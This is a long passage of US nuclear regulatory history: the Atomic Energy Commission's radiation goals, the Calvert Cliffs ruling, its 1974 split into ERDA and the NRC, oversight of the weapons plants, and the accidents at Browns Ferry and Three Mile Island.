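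It also proposed a goal of keeping the total dose to everyone living within fifty miles of a plant to no more than 400 person-rems a year for each 1,000 megawatts of generating capacity. Person-rems are the average dose in rems multiplied by the number of people. At the risk implied by Gofman and Tamplin's first estimate, a 1,000-megawatt plant that just met the goal would cause one extra cancer every five years.

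Holifield again threatened to withdraw his support, and some utility executives complained that the AEC had given in to Gofman and Tamplin. This time the commissioners went ahead with the new goals. Even Tamplin called them "a step in the right direction". Gofman was not satisfied, because the limit of 500 millirem was still the law and the new numbers were only goals. The goals also applied only to water-cooled power reactors, so the AEC had not tightened the rules for its own plants.

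### The transfer of public radiation standards in 1970

The AEC was also in a hurry because a new agency had taken over some of its authority and might act first. In July 1970 President Nixon announced that he would combine many federal pollution programmes in an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA took over the work of the Federal Radiation Council and the AEC's role in deciding how much radiation the general public could receive. The AEC still set the rules for workers and for what each plant released.

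In practice the AEC's authority was hard to separate from the EPA's, because a limit on the public's dose also indirectly limits what a plant can release. In 1971 Seaborg told William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, that the AEC should announce the new numbers because it had started work on them before the EPA existed. Ruckelshaus wanted to announce them himself to show the public that his agency set the standards. Their staffs settled on wording that presented the numbers as an exercise of the AEC's power over plant releases.

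The AEC had lost part of its jurisdiction more than four years before it closed. One decision about radiation, where to set the general limit, moved from an agency organised around a technology to the EPA, which was organised around pollution. The EPA made no plutonium and ran no reactors, so it could propose a lower limit without worrying about the cost to its own plants. But it still depended on the AEC to turn that limit into rules for particular plants.

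### The Hanford tank leak of 1973

Making plutonium at Hanford left intensely radioactive liquid, which the AEC's contractors stored in large underground tanks that no outside agency licensed. In the mid-1960s the Public Health Service argued with the AEC over radioactivity from Hanford's reactors in the Columbia River, until the US Geological Survey measured it at the AEC's request and found it within the standards. Outsiders could sample the river where it passed their towns, but it was much harder for them to notice a leak into the soil in the middle of a closed site.

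On June 8, 1973, the contractor's staff realised that a tank called 106-T was leaking. It had been losing liquid since about April 20, and roughly 115,000 gallons had gone into the ground. Workers regularly measured the depth of the liquid to detect leaks. They had done so throughout those seven weeks, and the level was falling, but their supervisors had not reviewed the readings properly. The AEC's own investigators concluded that the waste was still in dry soil, well above the groundwater.

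The instruments had worked, so better equipment alone would not have prevented the delay. An outside inspector might have missed the readings too, but a licensed operator would at least have had to explain them to someone other than its employer. The AEC owned the tank, paid the contractor, regulated safety and then investigated the accident. The 1974 law left the weapons sites under this kind of arrangement.

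### What environmental law required at Calvert Cliffs

The AEC also had to judge the effects of its own decisions under the National Environmental Policy Act, which Nixon signed on January 1, 1970. The act required federal agencies to write a "detailed statement" before taking any major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as licensing a reactor. The statement had to describe the likely effects, any unavoidable harm, the alternatives, the balance between short-term use and long-term productivity, and any resources the action would permanently use up. Congress told agencies to follow the law "to the fullest extent possible" but did not define the phrase.

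The AEC read the law narrowly. It believed that nuclear plants were cleaner than coal plants, and that other laws already covered their two main effects, radiation and warm water. Thompson also raised the problem of minor objections, asking his colleagues what they would do if an elderly lady objected to the hum of the transformers. The agency was short of staff too. In April 1970 it had 27 applications for construction permits and 22 for operating licences to review, and the average construction permit review had grown from ten months in 1967 to eighteen.

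The agency's lawyers warned the commissioners more than once that they might lose in court. In the autumn of 1970 the general counsel, Joseph Hennessey, told them that judges would probably find their draft rules too weak. The commissioners strengthened the rules somewhat and issued them that December.

The test case involved two reactors that the Baltimore Gas and Electric Company was building at Calvert Cliffs, Maryland, on Chesapeake Bay. The Sierra Club, the National Wildlife Federation and a local coalition sued the AEC. A commission appointed by Maryland's governor and a study by the Maryland Academy of Sciences had both concluded that the plant probably would not do serious harm to the bay, but the groups argued that the AEC had to investigate this itself before the company finished building.

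On July 23, 1971, a federal appeals court in Washington agreed with them on every main point. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that the AEC's "crabbed interpretation" of the law "makes a mockery of the Act".

| Issue | The AEC's rules, December 1970 | The court's ruling, July 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| Considering the environmental statement | A licensing board had to settle only the points that someone disputed | The AEC had to weigh environmental costs against benefits itself, even if nobody objected |
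| Starting date | People could raise these issues only in cases whose hearing notices came out after March 4, 1971 | A delay of this length was "shocking" |
| Other agencies' standards | The AEC would accept that a plant was satisfactory if it met them | The AEC had to make its own judgement and could ask for more |
| Plants under construction | A full review could wait until the operating licence | The AEC had to review them sooner and seriously consider a temporary halt |

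Wright's third point also meant that the AEC had to weigh warm water for every plant, though it had once been unable to consider it. His fourth point was that the AEC should examine a plant's effects while it was still practical to change the design. The unions had lost with a similar argument over Fermi 1 ten years earlier.

That August the AEC, under its new chairman, Schlesinger, decided not to appeal. Within six weeks of the ruling, it had published new rules that required its staff to make their own comparison of each plant's costs and benefits. Companies had to estimate the environmental effects of possible accidents, but they could leave out the worst kind, which the AEC considered too unlikely.

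Harold Price, the director of regulation, found that the ruling affected sixty licensing cases covering 83 reactors. He hoped to limit the delay to six months if he could hire sixty more qualified people. Others on his staff and in the industry expected licensing to stop for up to a year. Consolidated Edison complained that it would have to keep running older, dirtier power stations in New York while Indian Point 2 stood almost finished.

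Walker thinks the AEC would have caused less delay if it had complied fully from the start. He contrasts it with the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and other large projects. The corps had at least as much reason to resent the new law but took a much broader view of its duties under it. An agency with an interest in its own projects may be tempted to read such a law narrowly, but the corps's response suggests that the AEC's leaders could have chosen differently.

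## Why the commission was broken up in 1974

By the end of 1973 the AEC had lost the Calvert Cliffs case, and some of its own experts had contradicted it at the emergency cooling hearing. One explanation is that Congress abolished the agency because of disputes like these, to end the conflict between promoting nuclear power and regulating it. The NRC likewise describes its founding as a response to "widespread criticism" of the AEC's dual mandate.

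The other explanation is that President Nixon wanted one agency to run all federal energy research, and the AEC already had most of the laboratories and staff that such an agency would need. Once that agency, ERDA, had taken them, the regulators needed another agency. Histories from the Department of Energy tend to start with energy policy. Fehner and Holl's summary history of the department covers the 1974 law in a part called "Energy Crisis Reorganization", and Buck's history of ERDA begins with Nixon's energy proposals.

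How much the breakup can prove depends on why it happened. If Congress acted to end a conflict of interest, the 1974 law was a judgement on agencies that promote what they regulate. If the White House mainly wanted an energy agency, regulation might have been moved out of the AEC even if the regulators had done their job well.

### Nixon's 1971 plan

In January 1971 Nixon proposed replacing seven cabinet departments with four, each organised around a broad national goal. The idea came from an advisory council under Roy Ash, who later became Nixon's budget director. One of the four, the Department of Natural Resources, would be an enlarged Interior Department with five divisions, including one for energy and minerals. When Nixon sent Congress the details on March 25, the White House complained that each federal energy programme dealt with a single fuel and that no agency was responsible for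 a policy covering all fuels.

Under this plan, the new department would have set policy and funding for the AEC's research, but the AEC would have kept its regulators and gone on doing the research under its own name. In *Reorganization and Proposed Reorganization Relating to Energy and Natural Resources*, a 1973 study for Congress, Abbasi and Donnelly describe the agency as staying "basically intact".

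Senator Anderson had raised the idea of dividing the AEC's promotional and regulatory work in 1956. Nixon did not act on it in early 1971, even though he was redesigning half the cabinet, which is good evidence that the White House did not then consider the conflict between the two roles urgent. But the worst of the AEC's troubles came just afterwards. The failed Idaho cooling tests reached the front page of the *Washington Post* two months after Nixon sent his reorganization plan to Congress, and the Calvert Cliffs ruling came two months after that.

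The Senate Committee on Government Operations held hearings on the plan that spring and summer but never sent it to the full Senate. As energy shortages got more attention, critics also complained that energy would be only one division of a huge department.

### Schlesinger's changes at the AEC

James Schlesinger, an economist from the White House budget office, became the AEC's chairman in August 1971. He could change how the agency carried out its legal duties, but not the duties themselves. He accepted the Calvert Cliffs ruling and told the nuclear industry that autumn that it should no longer expect the AEC to fight its political battles. Science News headlined its report *AEC to Nuclear Industry: We're No Longer Your Protector* (1971). In November the AEC announced organisational changes to strengthen its regulatory programme.

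Schlesinger showed that a chairman could reduce the promotional side of the job without a new law. But a later chairman could have reversed this just as easily, and Schlesinger and the other commissioners were still responsible for both licensing and developing the breeder reactor. In 1973, the year Dixy Lee Ray succeeded Schlesinger, the commission itself asked for a legal separation of the two kinds of work.

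### The June 1973 proposal

On June 29, 1973, Nixon sent Congress a second plan. It kept the proposed natural resources department, with "energy" added to its name, but moved most energy research to an independent Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), whose head would report directly to the president. ERDA would take over almost all of the AEC except its regulatory arm, which would become a five-member Nuclear Energy Commission. Nixon also announced a five-year, $10 billion programme of energy research.

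The budgets give an idea of what the planners were thinking about. Abbasi and Donnelly report that the AEC programmes going to ERDA had cost about $2.25 billion in the 1973 budget, and those coming from the Interior Department only $72 million. The AEC's licensing and regulatory work accounted for about $40 million. Two months after the announcement, officials were still deciding which functions the new regulator would have, but they had not settled ERDA's internal organisation either, so the delay does not necessarily mean that regulation was an afterthought.

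The Senate Committee on Government Operations later explained why the 1973 plan divided the AEC when the 1971 plan had not. It said officials had come to see energy research as more important, had decided to build the plan around it, and wanted to make the best use of the AEC's facilities. It did not mention a conflict of interest in that explanation. This supports the energy explanation but does not independently confirm Abbasi and Donnelly's study, because they helped prepare that part of the committee's report.

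The White House also gave a regulatory reason, arguing that a commission with no duty to develop nuclear energy could concentrate on licensing and safety. This argument could appeal to people who wanted more careful reviews as well as those who wanted faster ones. Nixon wanted the country to build more nuclear plants, and he had reason to hope that a regulator with one job would process applications faster.

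The AEC would lose its name under the plan, but its laboratories, weapons plants and breeder programme would stay together in an agency that covered every source of energy. Its leaders therefore had less to lose than the change of name might suggest. Nixon also told Ray to review the country's energy research and recommend a programme for all of it, so the AEC was already planning work that its successor would do. She delivered her recommendations on December 1.

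### The oil embargo and the separate bill

In October 1973 Arab oil producers stopped selling oil to the United States because of its support for Israel in that month's war. The Senate committee reported that oil imports had already grown by a third in a year and now met 16 per cent of the nation's energy needs. Yet energy ranked only eighth among fourteen categories of federal research spending, and in fiscal 1973 received 3.8 per cent of the total.

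In a televised speech on November 7, Nixon asked Congress to consider ERDA separately from the rest of his reorganisation so that the controversial natural resources department would not delay it. In the passage the Senate committee quoted, he called for "unified direction" of the effort to make the country self-sufficient in energy. He asked for ERDA by name and did not mention the regulator, though the bills that followed covered both.

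The embargo explains why Congress moved quickly, but it cannot explain the decision to divide the AEC, because Nixon had proposed the division more than three months before the embargo began.

Representative Chet Holifield sponsored the House bill. He chaired the House Committee on Government Operations, which handled reorganisations, and was still listed as a member of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1974. He was unlikely to want to punish the AEC for being too easy on nuclear power, since he had twice threatened to stop supporting the agency when it wanted to tighten its radiation limits. The research half of the bill probably mattered more to him, because it kept the AEC's laboratories and reactor programmes together and gave them a larger purpose when Congress was ready to spend money on energy.

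The House passed the bill on December 19, six weeks after Nixon's speech, by 355 votes to 25, according to Voteview's record of House vote 525. In the previous roll call, members rejected an amendment by Representative Benjamin Rosenthal by 271 votes to 112. The League of Conservation Voters' *Alternative Energy Research* (1973) explains that ERDA would have had one branch for nuclear energy and another for all fossil fuels, but only a single branch for safety, environmental effects and energy conservation together. Rosenthal wanted to give conservation its own branch, and environmentalists feared that nuclear energy would otherwise dominate the agency.

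The league chose that amendment for its 1973 scorecard of members of Congress. Splitting the AEC seems to have been much less controversial than what ERDA would study. But the large majority for the bill does not show why members supported it, because a member could have voted for it out of concern for energy research alone or reactor safety alone.

### How Ribicoff's committee changed the bill

Abraham Ribicoff, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the Senate subcommittee that took up the bill. It heard witnesses on seven days between December 1973 and March 1974. The administration's witnesses all wanted Congress to act without delay. Most of the others also favoured the bill, and they were a mixed group. They included:

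- John Simpson, who ran Westinghouse's power systems company
- Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge
- James Ramey, a former AEC commissioner
- Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who had questioned the AEC's witnesses on emergency cooling
- Ralph Lapp, who had published the fallout pattern before the AEC did
- Harold Green, by now a law professor, who had co-written the 1961 study of the Joint Committee

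Reactor companies had their own reason to accept a separate regulator. As long as the AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power, opponents of any plant could argue that the agency had approved it because it wanted more reactors. That argument would be harder to make against a licence from an agency that neither built nor promoted reactors.

The environmental groups and the citizens' groups that fought licences worried that under the bill ERDA would favour nuclear energy and the new regulator might be too weak. The first worry was reasonable. The AEC would supply about $3.8 billion of ERDA's $4.2 billion budget for fiscal 1975 and, counting contractors' employees, nearly 91,000 of its 92,000 people, compared with thirteen from the National Science Foundation. Of the $724 million that the president wanted for nuclear fission research that year, $473 million was for the breeder. After hearing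 these criticisms, the committee called Ray and other AEC officials back on March 13, 1974, to answer them.

The committee then rewrote much of the bill. It gave conservation the separate branch that the House had refused and stated that no energy technology should get "unwarranted priority". Its changes to the bill's regulatory half are more useful for deciding between the two explanations.

| | Nixon's plan, March 1971 | The administration's bill, November 1973 | The Senate committee's bill, June 1974 |
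|---|---|---|---|
| The AEC's research | The AEC ran it, but a new department set policy and funding | ERDA took it over | ERDA took it over |
| Nuclear regulation | The AEC kept it | The AEC kept it under a new name, the Nuclear Energy Commission | A new Nuclear Safety and Licensing Commission took it over |
| The AEC's commissioners | They stayed in office | They became the new commission without another Senate vote | They could join the new commission only with the Senate's approval |

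The committee complained that the administration's bill would have "simply renamed" the AEC and left its regulatory division as it was. The regulators would also have relied on ERDA's staff or outside contractors for safety research, much as they had relied on Milton Shaw's division during the emergency cooling dispute. The committee gave the regulators a research office with its own staff, which it considered essential "to complete the separation of nuclear regulation from development".

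These changes are the best evidence for the conflict-of-interest explanation. If the regulators had only needed a new agency to house them, the administration's version would have been enough. Ribicoff's committee wanted them to be independent in practice, and had heard from several people who had spent years arguing that they were not.

The committee had other reasons to want a stronger regulator, which neither of the two explanations covers well. One was the industry's expected growth. The AEC predicted that the country would go from 43 reactors producing 6 per cent of its electricity to 1,000 producing 60 per cent by 2000. Another was the risk of theft, because companies would soon be handling large amounts of plutonium, which terrorists could use to make a bomb. An internal AEC study had called the protection of such materials in private hands "entirely inadequate", partly because it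 got less attention than reactor safety. The regulators were already responsible for both reactor safety and the protection of materials, so taking promotion away from the AEC would not have decided how they divided their time between the two. The committee gave the protection of nuclear materials its own director, with the same rank as the director of reactor safety.

The committee still did not oppose nuclear power. It warned that a serious accident or theft could be catastrophic for "both the Nation and the industry", and it expected ERDA to go on developing the breeder. The subcommittee approved the bill by five votes to none on April 9, and the full committee by ten to none on May 29. Even this committee's report of June 27 listed the consolidation of energy research first among the bill's purposes.

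### President Ford's signature

The Senate passed its version in August 1974, soon after Nixon resigned and Gerald Ford became president. In October, Holifield and Ribicoff each submitted the agreed text to their own house. The new regulator was now called the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The House accepted the agreement on October 9 by 372 votes to 1, according to Voteview.

The White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974) contains the advice Ford received before signing the bill. The budget office listed consolidating energy research first among the bill's three main purposes, followed by separating nuclear promotion from safety regulation, "a reform long sought by many groups", and creating a council to coordinate energy policy. The AEC recommended signing, although the bill abolished it. The Federal Energy Administration, which was responsible for energy conservation programmes,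 also recommended signing because it wanted central management of energy research, and gave no view on the separation. One of the budget office's memos called the October 11 event "the ERDA signing ceremony", after the new Energy Research and Development Administration.

Roy Ash's council proposed a plan in 1971 that left the AEC whole. As budget director in 1973, Ash defended its division to Congress, and in October 1974 he advised Ford to approve it. His position changed as the energy shortage worsened and criticism of the AEC grew, so it is hard to attribute the change to either one alone.

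### What each explanation leaves out

The energy explanation explains the timing well. The White House decided to divide the AEC when it decided to create ERDA, and the House passed the bill within weeks of being asked to hurry. It also explains Holifield's support. But a single energy research agency did not require an independent nuclear regulator. Nixon could have moved the whole AEC into ERDA, regulators included, and kept a director of regulation there. He could also have kept the AEC and given it research on coal, oil and solar power, since it already did some work on non-nuclear energy. Either plan would have put energy research in one place, but it would also have kept nuclear development and regulation in the same agency. Critics had attacked that arrangement since the Fermi 1 dispute, and by 1973 the AEC's own leaders no longer wanted to defend it.

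The conflict-of-interest explanation accounts for that reluctance and for the Senate committee's changes. It does much less to explain why the breakup came in 1974, since the conflict had been public since 1956 and the AEC had for years dealt with it by rearranging its own staff. It also doesn't explain why Congress left the agency that made nuclear weapons in charge of safety at its own weapons plants, where the conflict was at least as serious.

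In *Engineer Memoirs*, a collection of US Army engineers' recollections, an officer who was at the AEC when it closed remembered "several forces" behind the breakup, including the wish to broaden its work to other kinds of energy and the wish to separate regulation from development. He said that even years later he was not sure he fully understood the story.

The two successor agencies have usually emphasised different reasons for the breakup. The NRC (2014) describes the point of the 1974 law as "separating the regulator from the promoter", while the Department of Energy's histories present the law as one of the government's responses to the energy crisis. Wellock, a historian at the NRC, and Boyle, a historian at the Department of Energy, wrote the first detailed account of how the law passed. Boyle told the Department of Energy (2025) that their book describes "various factors" behind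 the AEC's abolition, and that the debates of 1974 still shape American energy policy.

The two explanations together fit the record better than either alone. The White House's energy plan gave Congress the occasion to divide the AEC, and almost nobody objected because the agency had been criticized for years. Ribicoff's committee then used the bill to make the regulator more independent than the administration had proposed. The 1974 votes are weak evidence about how much harm the dual mandate had done, because many members could have supported the bill for the sake of energy research. Commissioner Vance's explanation of his vote for the Fermi 1 permit is better evidence.

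## What the 1974 law separated and what it left together

Separation of functions means placing promotion and regulation under different officials or in different agencies. Making the AEC's regulators independent in practice took more than moving them into their own agency. Congress also had to decide who would control their research, what they could see inside ERDA, and which ERDA facilities would need their approval. It settled these questions differently for utility-owned reactors than for government-owned plants.

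### How the staff and duties divided

In the Energy Reorganization Act, Congress gave the NRC the AEC's "licensing and related regulatory functions". ERDA got every other function unless the Act provided otherwise, so any function Congress overlooked went to the agency that developed the technology.

About 6,320 of the AEC's employees went to ERDA and about 1,970 to the NRC. The NRC started with nearly a quarter of the AEC's federal staff, although the AEC's regulatory division had less than a fifth earlier in 1974. But contractors employed most of the people who did the government's atomic energy work. Buck (1982), in *A History of the Energy Research and Development Administration*, counts about 91,000 contractor employees at some fifty-five plants and laboratories, all under ERDA.

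Robert Seamans, a former Air Force secretary, became ERDA's first head. He put his headquarters in downtown Washington, twenty-five miles from the AEC's old offices in Germantown, Maryland. Buck suggests Seamans may have wanted to show that ERDA was not just the AEC under another name. The NRC's leadership had more continuity with the AEC, since its first chairman, William Anders, had been an AEC commissioner.

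Congress kept a five-member commission for the regulator, the NRC, and put a single administrator in charge of ERDA. No more than three commissioners could belong to one party, and the president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. The NRC also had its own budget, so the same five people no longer divided money between reactor developers and safety reviewers. Congress also specified that its spending limits for the NRC should reflect the growth of the nuclear industry.

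### Which of the Senate committee's changes survived

The administration's bill would have kept one director of regulation over three directorates, for rules, licensing and inspection. Senator Ribicoff's committee replaced this arrangement. In October 1974 the House and Senate agreed on a final text that kept most of the committee's changes but weakened several of them.

| Design choice | Senate committee's bill, June 1974 | Final Act, October 1974 |
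|---|---|---|
| Safety research | The regulator had its own research office and staff | Kept |
| ERDA's information and facilities | The regulator had guaranteed access | Kept; ERDA also had to do research for the NRC if the NRC paid |
| Protection against theft and sabotage | One bureau handled all of it | An office of equal rank handled nuclear materials, but the reactor office kept reactors |
| Dangerous defects | Companies' officers and employees had to report them or face civil or criminal penalties | Only directors and responsible officers had to report them, and the penalty was civil |
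| Abnormal events at licensed plants | The regulator told the public within 5 days | The NRC told the public within 15 days |
| Help for citizens' groups in licensing cases | The regulator supplied technical reports and considered requests for new studies | Dropped |
| Commissioners | The Senate approved them, and new ones needed technical qualifications | The Senate approved them; no technical qualifications |

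The Senate Committee on Government Operations had wanted to abolish the post of director of regulation so that the heads of reactor safety, materials security and research could report directly to the commissioners. In the final Act, Congress partly restored the post as an executive director for operations, but barred this official from preventing any of the three office heads from reporting directly to the commission. It also put all four on the same pay level. The commissioners therefore had someone to run the staff from day to day, and office heads could still bring them bad news directly.

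The final Act narrowed who had to report defects to the NRC. Under the committee's version, an engineer who found a dangerous flaw in a pump could have faced a penalty for keeping quiet. Under the final Act, the duty began when the information reached a company director or responsible officer, who faced a penalty only for "knowingly and consciously" failing to report it. Companies had to post the rule at their plants, so workers could at least see what their managers were required to report.

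The loss of technical help mattered to the groups that opposed licences. At the emergency cooling hearing, they had relied on legal threats and leaked documents. Under the committee's bill, the regulator would have had to give them existing reports and respond to good-faith requests for new studies. The committee had tried to limit delays by letting the licensing case continue while a group appealed a refusal. After 1974, the groups could still request documents under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Act did not entitle them to new studies by the NRC.

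Congress also gave the NRC a planning job that fit poorly with its role as a regulator. The NRC had a year to survey the country for "nuclear energy center" sites, each large enough for several reactors or fuel plants, and could then adopt policies to encourage companies to build there. The survey had a safety purpose, because clustering the plants might have reduced the transport of dangerous materials. But it also had to cover future electricity needs and the economic effects of each site, and a company might reasonably expect easier approval at a site its regulator had recommended.

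### A research office without laboratories

The director of the NRC's research office could propose research, pay for it and report the results to the commissioners without going through a reactor developer. Regulators had lacked that power when Milton Shaw controlled the money for emergency cooling tests. The Senate committee expected most of the AEC's 54 reactor safety research staff to move to the NRC.

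Those 54 people were managers, and outside contractors did all the research they supervised, mostly in buildings the AEC owned. The buildings went to ERDA, and Congress made ERDA provide "physical access" to them and carry out research the NRC requested. The Loss-of-Fluid Test reactor in Idaho, for example, stayed with ERDA, while the NRC paid for its tests.

Building a second set of laboratories would have been expensive and taken years. Sharing ERDA's laboratories gave the NRC immediate access to the best equipment and staff in the country, but it also meant that the NRC paid for research by people whose main employer developed reactors. The NRC could now choose the research questions and read the full results, which dealt with the worst of the AEC's problems. However, a laboratory that depended on ERDA contracts could still have a reason to soften its findings.

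The wording of the staff transfer also limited the NRC's research. The White House budget director was to move the people the NRC needed for "confirmatory assessment", meaning research to check whether a design was safe enough to license. That covered testing a manufacturer's claims about its cooling system, but it gave the NRC less basis for inventing a better system, which remained closer to ERDA's work.

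### ERDA facilities that needed a licence

Congress let the NRC regulate some of ERDA's projects. ERDA needed a licence for a demonstration breeder reactor if the reactor supplied a utility's grid or if ERDA ran it to show that the design suited commercial use. The same rule covered other demonstration reactors, except those that already existed. Even the administration's bill had included some licensing of this kind.

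The Senate committee broadened it to speed up later licences. The committee thought that if regulators studied a new type of reactor while ERDA was still demonstrating it, they would understand the design better by the time companies applied to build their own.

The rule mattered most for the Clinch River Breeder Reactor, planned for Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Buck reports that ERDA took direct charge of the project in May 1976, with the Tennessee Valley Authority and the Chicago utility Commonwealth Edison as partners, and hoped to start the reactor in 1984. ERDA had to persuade a separate commission that the reactor was safe, whereas under the AEC the commissioners promoting the breeder would also have had the final say on its safety.

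ERDA still decided for itself whether the country needed the project. It had inherited a 4,500-page draft environmental statement from the AEC. A review committee under Robert Fri, ERDA's deputy administrator, concluded that future energy needs justified continuing breeder research. But in April 1977 President Carter put off commercial breeders indefinitely, mainly because he feared the spread of nuclear weapons. Congress stopped paying for Clinch River in 1983, before it was finished.

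Congress also required NRC licences for some sites storing high-level waste, the intensely radioactive material left after reactors have used their fuel. Sites that took waste from licensed companies needed a licence, as did sites for ERDA's own waste if the government had expressly authorised them for long-term storage. The older tanks at Hanford, including the one that leaked in 1973, held waste only until someone found a permanent place for it, so they stayed outside the NRC's authority.

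### The plants that ERDA continued to regulate itself

ERDA took over the AEC's weapons plants, production reactors and research reactors, along with responsibility for their safety. In each section that set up one of the NRC's three offices, Congress stated that nothing there limited ERDA's responsibility for the safety or security of its own activities. The Senate committee expected ERDA to run the weapons work much as the AEC had.

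The committee knew this left a gap. It wrote that ERDA's assistant administrator for environment and safety should inspect and audit the whole agency, because the NRC would have no licensing authority over these activities. It mentioned leaks of high-level waste and the theft of weapons materials. The assistant administrator would have the same rank as the official in charge of weapons, which could help in a dispute between them. But both worked for the same administrator, who had to meet the military's orders for bombs. The Act created the post but did not spell out any power to inspect.

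There were reasons to keep the NRC out. Much of the work was secret, and the NRC already had far more civilian reactors coming than its staff could easily review. A licensing dispute could also have stopped the production of weapons that the president had ordered. Secrecy was the weakest of these reasons, since the government could have given inspectors security clearances. The risk to production was more serious, but Congress could have dealt with it by letting the president overrule the NRC in an emergency.

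Congress asked ERDA and the Defense Department to spend a year studying whether to move the weapons programme elsewhere. In January 1976, according to Buck, Seamans recommended keeping it in ERDA with a separate budget. He thought splitting management from funding would harm the programme, and he valued the weapons laboratories' work on other kinds of energy. The study was about which agency should run the programme, and moving the plants to the Defense Department would not have given them an outside safety inspector.

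ERDA also tried to separate functions internally, much as the AEC had done in 1961. One division managed civilian and military waste, and another handled environmental oversight of that work. The overseers could give independent advice, but they still worked for the agency that owned the waste and paid for any repairs.

### Contamination at the weapons plants

When the new Department of Energy absorbed ERDA in 1977, it took over both the weapons plants and the job of regulating their nuclear safety. During the 1980s the public learned how much contamination some of the plants had released.

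In 1983 the department disclosed that about 2.4 million pounds of mercury were lost or unaccounted for at its Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge. Workers there had used mercury in the 1950s and early 1960s to separate the lithium needed for hydrogen bombs. Some of the mercury had reached a creek that ran through the town. In 1986 the department released about 19,000 pages of records on Hanford, which revealed large releases of radioactive iodine in the 1940s, including a deliberate one in December 1949 that was part of a secret experiment.

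Both cases began long before 1974, so the division of the AEC cannot have caused them. They are evidence of how the AEC, and the Army before it, regulated themselves. The 1974 law has more to do with the delay in disclosure, because it left these sites under an owner that could keep old records closed, with no outside nuclear regulator that could demand them.

The uranium plant at Fernald, Ohio, northwest of Cincinnati, is a better test because its problems continued under the new department. In 1984 neighbours learned that faulty dust collectors had released nearly 300 pounds of enriched uranium oxide. They also learned that uranium had contaminated several private wells, something officials had known since 1981. Residents sued the contractor, and in 1989 the government agreed to pay $78 million. The contractor had argued that it was following the government's orders, a defence that a licensed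 private company could not have used against its regulator.

An NRC licence would not have covered mercury, which is poisonous but not radioactive, much as the AEC's authority had not covered Vermont Yankee's warm water. Environmental law proved more useful at Oak Ridge. The department claimed that the Atomic Energy Act exempted Y-12 from the federal law on hazardous waste, but a federal court in Tennessee rejected that claim in 1984. Environmental agencies could then enforce the law inside a weapons plant, even though the department still regulated its own radiation.

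### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 drew attention to the department's own reactors. Hanford's N Reactor, like the Chernobyl reactor, used graphite to slow neutrons, and it lacked the kind of containment building the NRC required at commercial plants. The department shut it down in January 1987 for safety improvements and never restarted it. Later that year, a National Academy of Sciences committee found that the department relied almost entirely on its contractors to identify safety problems at its production reactors, and recommended independent outside oversight.

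Senator John Glenn of Ohio had been pressing for such oversight. In September 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in that year's defence authorisation law. The president appoints the board's five members with the Senate's approval, and the board has its own technical staff. It is outside the Department of Energy and does not build weapons or run plants.

The board reviews the department's safety standards, the design of new defence facilities and the way existing ones operate. It can investigate accidents, hold hearings and demand documents. When it finds a problem, it sends a public recommendation to the secretary of energy, who must accept or reject it publicly and give reasons for any rejection. If the secretary accepts it, the department must produce a plan to carry it out. If the board thinks the danger is severe or immediate, it also sends the recommendation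 to the president, who makes the decision.

The board cannot license a plant, fine a contractor or order anyone to stop work. Congress gave it a role much like that of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards after 1957, whose advice was public but not binding. Because the board's recommendations are public, the secretary has a strong political reason to take them seriously. Because they are not binding, decisions about weapons stay with officials who answer to the president, and a secretary willing to accept public criticism can refuse a recommendation. The board's oversight did not cover the assembly or testing of weapons until Congress added them in 1991.

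In 1996 the department announced that it would seek outside regulation of its nuclear facilities, and it ran trials with the NRC at a few sites, but it dropped the plan in 1999. It therefore still regulates nuclear safety at most of its defence plants itself, with advice from an outside body, an arrangement that Congress decided in 1974 was not good enough for power stations.

### The end of the Joint Committee

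The board's first chairman, John Conway, had once run the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had been gone for twelve years when he became chairman. The committee had kept its authority over both of the AEC's successors for two years after the AEC closed, so the same legislators still wrote the laws for both promoting and regulating nuclear power.

Holifield, a member of the committee, sponsored the House bill in 1974. The committee was therefore less defeated than it sounds in a history quoted by the blog Atomic Insights, which describes reformers as having to "disarm" it before they could reorganise federal energy work. Still, critics called it "outmoded" and accused it of a "proprietary interest" in nuclear energy at the expense of other sources, and Congress was already weakening its special claim to information. The 1974 Act required ERDA to keep "the appropriate congressional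 committees" fully informed about all its work, which now included coal and solar energy.

The committee also lost the people best able to defend it. Senator Anderson retired in 1973, Holifield and Representative Hosmer at the end of 1974, and Senator John Pastore, its last chairman, at the end of 1976. In January 1977 the House took away the committee's power to handle legislation and divided its work among five other committees. The Senate made a similar change in February. The committee had almost nothing left to do when a law formally abolished it that September.

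In the Senate, the energy committee took over the development of civilian nuclear power, and the environment committee took over its regulation. A committee concerned mainly with protecting the environment now oversaw the NRC's budget and rules. But no single committee oversaw the whole technology any more. A senator who wanted to compare safety at a power station with safety at a plutonium plant had to deal with separate committees, because the weapons programme had gone to the Armed Services Committee.

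## Whether separation made regulation better

Congress left promotion out of the NRC's duties, but whether this made regulation better depends on whether "better" means fewer accidents, more public trust, sounder decisions or lower costs for companies and their customers. These aims can conflict. A regulator that refused every reactor would have a perfect safety record, but the country would get no nuclear electricity. The years before and after 1975 are also hard to compare because inflation, electricity demand and the size of reactors were changing, and nobody can know how an undivided AEC would have handled these changes.

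### Accidents and public trust

In March 1975, two months after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work, a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to electrical cable insulation while using a candle to look for air leaks. According to the NRC's short history, the fire burned for over seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment. The AEC had licensed the plant, so the fire is little evidence of how well the new agency regulated.

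On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open in the second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and water escaped from the core. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators did not realise that the reactor was losing water and cut the emergency flow to a trickle. About half of the core melted. The AEC, the NRC and the industry had assumed that a loss of water would most likely start with a break in a large pipe, the accident at issue in the 1972–73 hearing. They had paid much less attention to small failures and operators' mistakes.

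The containment building at Three Mile Island held, and fewer than 20 of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 in the reactor escaped. About 144,000 people left the area. Studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer that could be attributed to the accident.

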